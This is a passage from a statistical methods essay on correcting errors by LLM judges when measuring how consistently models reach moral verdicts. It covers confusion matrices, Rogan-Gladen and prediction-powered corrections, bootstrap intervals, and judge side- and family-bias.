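| 40-60 | 0.97 | 42-58, 0.98 bits | 28-72, 0.86 bits |
| 0-100 | 0 | 10-90, 0.47 bits | 0-100, 0 bits |

The symmetric judge never lowers the entropy, because its errors move every split towards 50-50. With more than two verdicts, the judge still never lowers the entropy if M is symmetric, which means, for example, that it mistakes "wrong" for "undecided" as often as "undecided" for "wrong". The one-sided judge moves every split towards all "permissible", which raises the entropy when most answers condemn cancelling and lowers it when most permit it.

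A two-verdict judge's errors pull the measured share of "wrong" verdicts towards a fixed value, and leave the share unchanged only if it already equals that value. If the judge recognises a fraction a of condemnations and b of permissions, the fixed value is (1 − b) / (2 − a − b). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. This judge overestimates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and underestimates it when the true figure is above 75%.

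One-sided errors can come from the judge's own prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that when most of the worked examples in the prompt were acceptances, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. A confusion matrix therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and researchers who change the examples have to measure the matrix again.

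Judges can also err towards the neutral category. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three small models on tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% opposed it, 16.4% favoured it and 16.1% did neither. Two of the models labelled only 43.9% of the tweets as opposed, and the third only 27.9%, because they labelled many opposing tweets "none". If the share in favour had stayed at 16.4%, the drop to 43.9% would have raised the entropy of the labels from 1.23 to 1.48 bits.

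When a model's answers are all undecided, the measured entropy depends only on the row of M for undecided answers. Suppose a model answers the Saturday question "it depends" ten times, so the true entropy is zero. Two judges can both mislabel all ten answers and still produce different entropies. If a judge labels them all "permissible", the measured entropy is still zero. If it labels five "permissible" and five "wrong", the measured entropy is 1 bit.

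### Errors that repeat across a question

The formula for q describes averages, and the same average error rate can affect individual questions very differently. Suppose there are a hundred questions, each with ten answers that agree on the verdict, and a judge mislabels 10% of all the answers.

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times and gives the same verdict every time it answers a given question. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of misreading each answer, about 65 of the questions will have at least one wrong label, and the average entropy over all the questions will be 0.38 bits instead of zero. If the judge instead misreads all ten answers to ten of the questions in the same way and makes no other mistakes, its error rate is still 10%, but the entropy is correctly zero for every question, even though ten of the verdicts are wrong.

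Real judges probably fall between these cases. A model often opens its answers to one question similarly, so a phrase that causes one judging error may cause the same error in most of the ten answers. A confusion matrix can't show this because it counts errors without recording which question they came from.

Checking whether the judge's errors cluster by question requires several hand-labelled answers per question. If the judge misreads 10% of answers and its errors are independent, it will misread both answers in only 1% of pairs from the same question. If it misreads either all of a question's answers or none of them, it will misread both in 10% of pairs. A researcher who labels one answer from each of a hundred questions can estimate the overall error rate well but can't tell whether errors cluster.

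### Judging each answer more than once

A judge also samples its output, so it may label the same answer differently on a second reading. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. With two labels and equal noise on every answer, 70% repetition means that the judge departs from its usual label in 18% of readings. The judge's randomness alone would then give ten answers with the same verdict an expected label split of 82% to 18%, which has an entropy of 0.69 bits.

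To measure this noise, the researcher has the judge read every answer several times and applies the chain rule:

H(label) = I(label; answer) + H(label given answer)

H(label) is the entropy of all the labels pooled. H(label given answer) is the average entropy of the labels that a single answer receives. This entropy can only come from the judge. The remaining term, the mutual information I, is the part of H(label) that depends on which answer the judge was reading. Here are three invented sets of ten answers, in which the judge reads each answer ten times.

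| Labels | Pooled entropy (bits) | Within answers | Between answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every answer gets "wrong" in nine readings of ten | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Nine answers always get "wrong", one always gets "permissible" | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Eight answers get "wrong" in nine readings of ten, two get it in one of ten | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

All the spread in the top row is judge noise. In the middle row, none of the spread is random, but the answer that differs from the rest may really permit the act, or it may condemn the act and be misread by the judge every time. More readings by the same judge can't distinguish these cases, because the label would be the same in both.

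The bottom row shows why the between-answers figure shouldn't be reported as the verdict entropy. Taking the most common label for each answer gives an 8-2 split and an entropy of 0.72 bits, twice the 0.36 bits left after subtracting the noise. Subtraction removes too much entropy because the noise also blurs the real difference between the two groups of answers. It is better to take a majority vote across the repeated readings of each answer. If each reading has an independent 10% chance of error, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the false entropy for a question whose answers all give the same verdict falls from 0.47 to 0.18 bits.

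Three readings of each answer are enough for a majority vote but too few to measure the judge's noise. With a 10% error rate, the measured entropy within an answer would average about 0.25 bits instead of 0.47, another case of small-sample bias. Lowering the judge's temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem either. The measured noise falls to almost nothing, but an answer that the judge used to label both ways now gets the same label every time, and that label may be wrong.

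Huang's repeated readings show that a judge's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy. Label changes across three readings amount to about 0.002 bits of noise per answer for the Claude judge and 0.007 for the GPT judge. Yet the GPT judge disagreed with the human coder on more than a fifth of the hard cases, and random noise can explain almost none of that disagreement.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports the same problem with school essays. Twelve judges scored up to 2,377 essays at least three times each. One or two readings were enough for a reproducible score, but the judges' average severity differed by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, though all correlated about equally well with human scores. Sunkavalli concludes that repeated scoring makes a biased score more precise without removing the bias. Correcting a judge against human scores on 30 to 100 essays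 removed most of the removable error.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

With hand-labelled answers, the researcher can estimate the judge's error rates and reverse their effect. Rogan and Gladen published the two-category formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges:

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Here p and q are the true and observed shares of "wrong", and a and b are the fractions of condemnations and permissions that the judge labels correctly. For the symmetric judge that labelled 74% of answers "wrong", the true share is (0.74 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.80. This correction brings the entropy back down from 0.83 to 0.72 bits.

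The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the verdicts. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the observed share. At J = 0.8, one extra "wrong" label among ten answers raises the estimate by 12.5 percentage points. If all ten labels are "wrong", the estimate is 112.5%, which the researcher has to cut to 100%.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that covers the chance variation in both the answers and the hand labels. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected share is

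[q(1 − q)/n + p² a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − p)² b(1 − b)/m₀] / J²

where n is the number of answers that only the judge labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of hand-labelled condemnations and permissions. Suppose a researcher has 100 judged answers to the Saturday question and 50 hand-labelled examples of each verdict. The symmetric judge's 74% becomes 80%, give or take 14 points, so the entropy could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.92 bits. With ten answers, the margin is 35 points and the interval includes both unanimity and an even split.

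Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. It reduced the bias for all six models they examined. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide with a tenth of the human votes used for calibration.

Lee and colleagues derive when using a judge gives a more precise estimate than spending the same effort labelling the model's answers by hand. Even with unlimited judged answers and an even split between verdicts, a judge that is equally accurate on both verdicts must be right at least 85% of the time to help. If it is right 90% of the time, it helps only when the true share of either verdict is between 17% and 83%. For questions where a model nearly always reaches the same verdict, hand-labelling a sample of its answers is therefore more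 precise. None of the seven judges in the Chatbot Arena comparison was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The formula also fails if one of the error rates is estimated from very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the calibration set included only three such items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

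### Three or more verdicts

With more categories, the correction inverts the whole matrix:

p = q M⁻¹

Lee and colleagues simulated this with six grades and a judge biased towards the middle ones. Of 1,000 papers, 250 were truly "weak accept". The judge's count averaged 312, and the corrected estimate was 265. The corrected estimates also varied more from run to run than the judge's own counts.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) applies this method to Reddit comments about the war between Israel and Gaza. The correction depends on the error rates staying the same throughout the period, and according to the paper, new topics or changes in rhetoric could alter them. One annotator supplied the reference labels, so any habit that annotator has in reading ambiguous comments carries over into the correction.

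Small changes in the judge's labels can greatly change the corrected estimate. In the first section's invented example, the judge labelled 67 of 100 answers "wrong", 28 "permissible" and 5 undecided, and inverting the confusion matrix recovered the true counts of 60, 25 and 15. If the judge labelled another hundred answers and marked eight as undecided instead of five, with three fewer marked "wrong", the estimated share of undecided answers would rise from 15% to 32%. If it marked only two as undecided, with three more marked "wrong", the estimate would be −2%. The judge correctly labels only one in five undecided answers, so each additional undecided label raises the estimate by several answers.

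If a judge never uses a category, that column of M contains only zeros, so M has no inverse. The true shares can't be recovered because different sets of shares produce the same labels. Suppose a judge labels committed answers correctly but splits undecided ones evenly between "wrong" and "permissible". A 50-50 split in its labels could come from a model that always commits and splits evenly (a true entropy of 1 bit), one that is always undecided (0 bits), or one whose answers fall equally into all three categories (1.58 bits).

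Elkins and Chun's GPT-4o-mini judge, which never used two of its labels, has this problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a judge checked the conversations of commercial AI agents that handle transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Because there were no flags to scale up, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the defect rate was zero or below.

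M also has no inverse if the judge treats two kinds of answer identically, even if it uses every label. Merging those two categories makes the correction possible but loses the distinction between them. To keep them separate, the researcher needs a better prompt, another judge or a method that doesn't invert the matrix.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge's average mistake directly. A researcher hand-labels a random sample of the answers, compares the two sets of labels on that sample, and adds the difference to the judge's share for the rest:

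corrected share = judge's share on the unlabelled answers + (hand-labelled share − judge's share on the labelled sample)

Suppose a judge labels 74% of 1,000 answers to the Saturday question as "wrong". In another 100 answers, the judge labels 75 as "wrong" and the researcher labels 81 as "wrong". The corrected share is 74% + (81% − 75%) = 80%.

The method works for any number of verdicts because it corrects each category separately, without inverting a matrix. If the judge never labels an answer undecided but the researcher finds that 15% of the hand-labeled sample is undecided, the estimate is 0 + 15 = 15%. The judge adds no information about that category, so the estimate is only as precise as one from the hand labels alone.

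A variant called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

corrected share = hand-labelled share + λ × (judge's share on the unlabelled answers − judge's share on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen without looking at the labels, and derives the λ that minimizes its variance. The paper's formulas give these margins for the symmetric judge and a true 80-20 split, with 100 hand-labelled answers and 1,000 others.

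| Method | 95% margin (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Hand labels only | 7.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8.1 |
| PPI | 6.7 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 5.6 |

In this example, Rogan-Gladen is slightly worse than leaving out the judge. PPI also performed better than Rogan-Gladen across a wide range of settings in Chen and colleagues' simulations.

The advantage depends on drawing the hand-labelled sample at random from the answers to be measured. Suppose the researcher reuses hand labels from another dilemma, where the model's answers split evenly. The symmetric judge's errors cancel out in that sample, so the average difference between judge and human is zero. PPI then leaves the estimate for the Saturday question at 74%, while Rogan-Gladen still gives 80%, because it only requires the judge's error rates for each true verdict to be the same in both dilemmas.

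*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this kind of mismatch. As the true share in the calibration set varied from 30% to 70%, Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The paper's own method, which calibrates the judge's numerical scores, was off by 14 points at both 30% and 70%.

This is a problem for studies of moral uncertainty, which need a separate entropy for each dilemma. A hundred hand labels spread over twenty dilemmas leave five per dilemma, too few for PPI to help much. Pooling all hundred labels into one confusion matrix gives less noisy estimates of the judge's error rates, but assumes those rates are the same for every dilemma.

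The choice of method also affects which answers to label. For a confusion matrix, the researcher can add extra examples of a rare verdict, because each row is estimated separately. But picking extra examples by the judge's own label, as with Henestrosa and colleagues' ambivalent answers, makes the judge's recall look too high unless the researcher reweights the sample.

### From corrected shares to an entropy

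An unbiased estimate of the shares doesn't give an unbiased entropy. Suppose a method estimates a true share of 80% as 70% half the time and 90% the other half. The estimates average 80%, but their entropies are 0.88 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.68 instead of 0.72. Entropy is a curve that bends downwards, so variation in the shares lowers it on average. For two verdicts, the loss is roughly

variance of the estimated share / (2 ln 2 × p(1 − p)) bits

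Correcting for judge errors removes the bias they cause but increases the bias from having few answers, because dividing by J makes the estimated shares vary more. With ten answers drawn from an 80-20 split, a perfect judge's labels would underestimate the entropy by about 0.07 bits on average. Correcting the symmetric judge's labels roughly doubles that underestimate, even if the error rates are known exactly.

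With only ten answers, correcting for judge errors can make the entropy estimate worse. The true entropy is 0.72 bits. Averaged over all possible samples of ten, the estimate is 0.75 bits from the symmetric judge's raw labels and 0.60 from the corrected shares. The raw estimate is close only because the judge's errors raise it and the small sample lowers it by a similar amount. With a hundred answers, these biases no longer cancel, and the averages are about 0.82 bits for the raw labels and 0.71 for the corrected shares. A researcher who plans to correct for judge errors should sample far more than ten answers per question.

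A bootstrap gives an interval for the corrected entropy by repeating the whole calculation on resampled data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, resamples the judged answers and the hand-labelled ones separately, so that the interval reflects both sources of error. For one moral question with a confusion matrix, the steps are:

1. Draw the same number of judged answers at random, with replacement, and calculate the label shares.
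2. Draw the hand-labelled answers in the same way and recalculate M.
3. Correct the shares, set any negative ones to zero, rescale them to add up to 1 and compute the entropy.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

PPI works the same way, with the average difference between the judge's and the human's labels in place of M. If the hand labels include several answers to each of many questions, the researcher should draw whole questions in step 2, keeping each question's answers together, because the judge's errors on the same question may be correlated.

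Resampling ten identical labels always produces ten identical labels, so the bootstrap interval doesn't allow for verdicts that never appeared. The same downward bias also affects the resampled entropies. If only three of a hundred hand-labelled answers are undecided, about 5% of the draws in step 2 will contain none, so M will lack a row. Resampling separately within each true verdict avoids this, but three examples are still too few to estimate reliably how the judge labels undecided answers.

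Converting only the ends of an interval for the shares into entropies can miss the maximum, as it did for the undecided answers on gun licensing. An interval from 40% to 70% has entropies of 0.97 and 0.88 bits at its ends, but the entropy reaches 1 bit at 50%.

### When error rates differ between questions

All these corrections for individual questions rely on an assumption about the judge's errors on questions with few or no hand labels, usually that M is the same for every question. The judge's overall accuracy can still vary between questions. For example, if it often misreads undecided answers, it will make more mistakes on a question that attracts many of them, and M already accounts for this. But the correction will be wrong if the judge is worse at recognising the same verdict on some questions than on others.

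A judge could plausibly make more errors on ambiguous moral questions than on clear ones. Answers usually condemn robbery bluntly, but they may express sympathy while condemning someone for cancelling on a friend. Suppose a judge mislabels 2% of answers to clear questions and 18% of answers to ambiguous ones, for an average of 10%, and the model's true split is 80-20 on both kinds of question.

| Entropy (bits) | Clear question | Ambiguous question |
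| --- | --- | --- |
| True verdicts | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Judge's raw labels | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Corrected with the average error rate | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Corrected with each question's own rate | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The raw labels make the model seem more uncertain about the ambiguous question, and correcting with the average error rate widens this false gap from 0.15 to 0.24 bits. Anyone testing whether models are less certain about harder dilemmas would find a difference caused entirely by the judge's errors.

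Fiedler measured how much error rates can vary by having two judges grade two models' answers to mathematics and biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.40 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5's on mathematics, but only 0.09 and 0.38 on biology. When J is 0.09, the correction multiplies any error in the observed share by about eleven. The stronger judge, Gemma 4, had almost the same J for both models on mathematics, but on biology its J was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5.

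Using the judge's error rates for one model to correct the results of both models can reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's cases, the corrected difference in accuracy was negative with high confidence when the true difference was positive. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, sharing the error rates produced more bias than making no correction. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, before trusting a corrected comparison. If the interval for the difference between the models' error rates includes zero, the rates may still differ, because a small calibration set often can't reveal a real difference.

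The same check works for questions. The researcher sorts the dilemmas into clear and ambiguous ones before looking at the judge's labels, then hand-labels answers from each group and compares the two confusion matrices row by row. If the judge's error rates were 2% and 18%, fifty answers per group would contain about one error and nine errors, a difference usually large enough to notice. Detecting smaller differences takes more labels. If the matrices differ, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group with its own matrix. Their example is separate matrices for short and long responses, which could also suit moral advice.

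Hand-labelling only the answers that are easiest to find overstates the judge's accuracy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that a correction is inaccurate if errors are concentrated in the items with the most weight in the estimate and the calibration set doesn't reflect this. In a study of moral uncertainty, the ambiguous questions often matter most. For example, a calibration set without Huang's endowment dilemma would have missed nearly half of the disagreements between the two judges.

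A judge's error rates can also change over time. In Sunkavalli's study, all five changes of model version shifted the judge's severity, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. Giving the judge a fixed set of hand-labelled moral answers whenever its version changes would serve the same purpose.

### Do judges favour a side?

Errors in one direction are more worrying on moral questions because the judge may itself favor one side. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models on questions that divide people, including 143 moral dilemmas. The models often called a question debatable when they answered it themselves, but usually picked a winner when they compared an argument for each side, even though they could declare a tie. After debates between two models, a judge picked a winner about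 as often whichever models had debated.

The results were less uniform when the judges scored each argument separately. On moral dilemmas, some models were more neutral as judges than as answerers, and others were less neutral. Radharapu and colleagues' judges had to decide which argument was better. A judge that extracts a verdict only has to report what an answer concludes, and it can do that accurately even if it prefers the other side.

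*PoliticsBench* (2026) is closer to verdict extraction because its judges rated the political lean of a text. Three judges gave a deliberately balanced response an average of 15.5 on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning, compared with 50.1 for a clearly left-leaning response and −62.3 for a clearly right-leaning one. The judges agreed closely about the balanced response, so averaging their scores didn't remove the lean. This was a single response, and people might also have seen a slight lean in it. If the pattern holds for moral answers, judges could label ten balanced replies as all taking the same side. The entropy would then be zero, and the judges wouldn't disagree in a way that revealed the mistake.

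*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used judge models from China, the EU and the US to classify political answers and took a majority vote, on the grounds that a model's leanings affect its labels. Voting reduces the effect of leanings that the judges don't share.

Mirrored pairs of answers would directly test whether a judge is biased towards one side of a moral dilemma. The researcher writes "I lean towards keeping the promise, though I could easily be persuaded otherwise" and "I lean towards cancelling, though I could easily be persuaded otherwise", then writes similar pairs for many other hedges and dilemmas. An unbiased judge should count hedged answers as commitments equally often on both sides. The difference between the two rates measures the judge's bias, and nobody has to decide how firm an answer must be to count as a commitment.

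### Do judges favour their own family's answers?

A judge may also treat its own answers, or those of a related model, differently. The evidence is mixed, and nearly all of it concerns judgments of answer quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the other judges ranked them. Hiding the models' names reduced this bias by only about 8%.

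A judge's bias toward its own model family is hard to measure because a strong family deserves to win more often. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show that Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi hardly at all if we compare each judge's preference for its own family's answers with its preference for other families' answers. They instead compared different judges on answers from the same family. Answers from all four families did better with a related judge than with the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and Yi's bias was as large as Qwen's. Familiar wording may be part of the reason, since text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

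*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference. It compared each judge's scores with human scores and with those of unrelated judges, and the effects for three families were all close to zero. The languages, tasks and models differed from those in Awuni and colleagues' study, so both results could be right.

Judging quality also seems much less stable than reading a stated decision. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, their judges changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Huang's judges almost never changed a label in a similar test. A family preference of several points in one task is therefore weak evidence of its size in the other. Liking an answer also doesn't push a judge to read its verdict in a particular direction.

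Studies of verdicts give some evidence that judges don't treat their own model's answers differently. Both judges in Timoneda's audit were also among the systems it tested, and the results held when Timoneda recalculated them with each judge's scores alone. In Huang's data, the GPT and Claude judges agreed on 3,511 of 3,514 answers written by GPT-5.5, a higher rate than on the other answers. If the GPT judge treated its own model's answers differently, we would expect the two judges to disagree more often on those answers.

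Awuni and colleagues' comparison would also work for verdicts. A researcher could count how often a Claude judge and a GPT judge each mark the same Claude answers as uncommitted, then do the same for GPT answers. If the Claude judge just has a lower threshold for calling an answer committed, the gap between the judges should be similar for both sets. A larger gap on the Claude answers would point to a family effect, or to a kind of hedging that Claude models use more and the two judges classify differently. Hand-labeling the answers the judges disagree on could help distinguish these two explanations.
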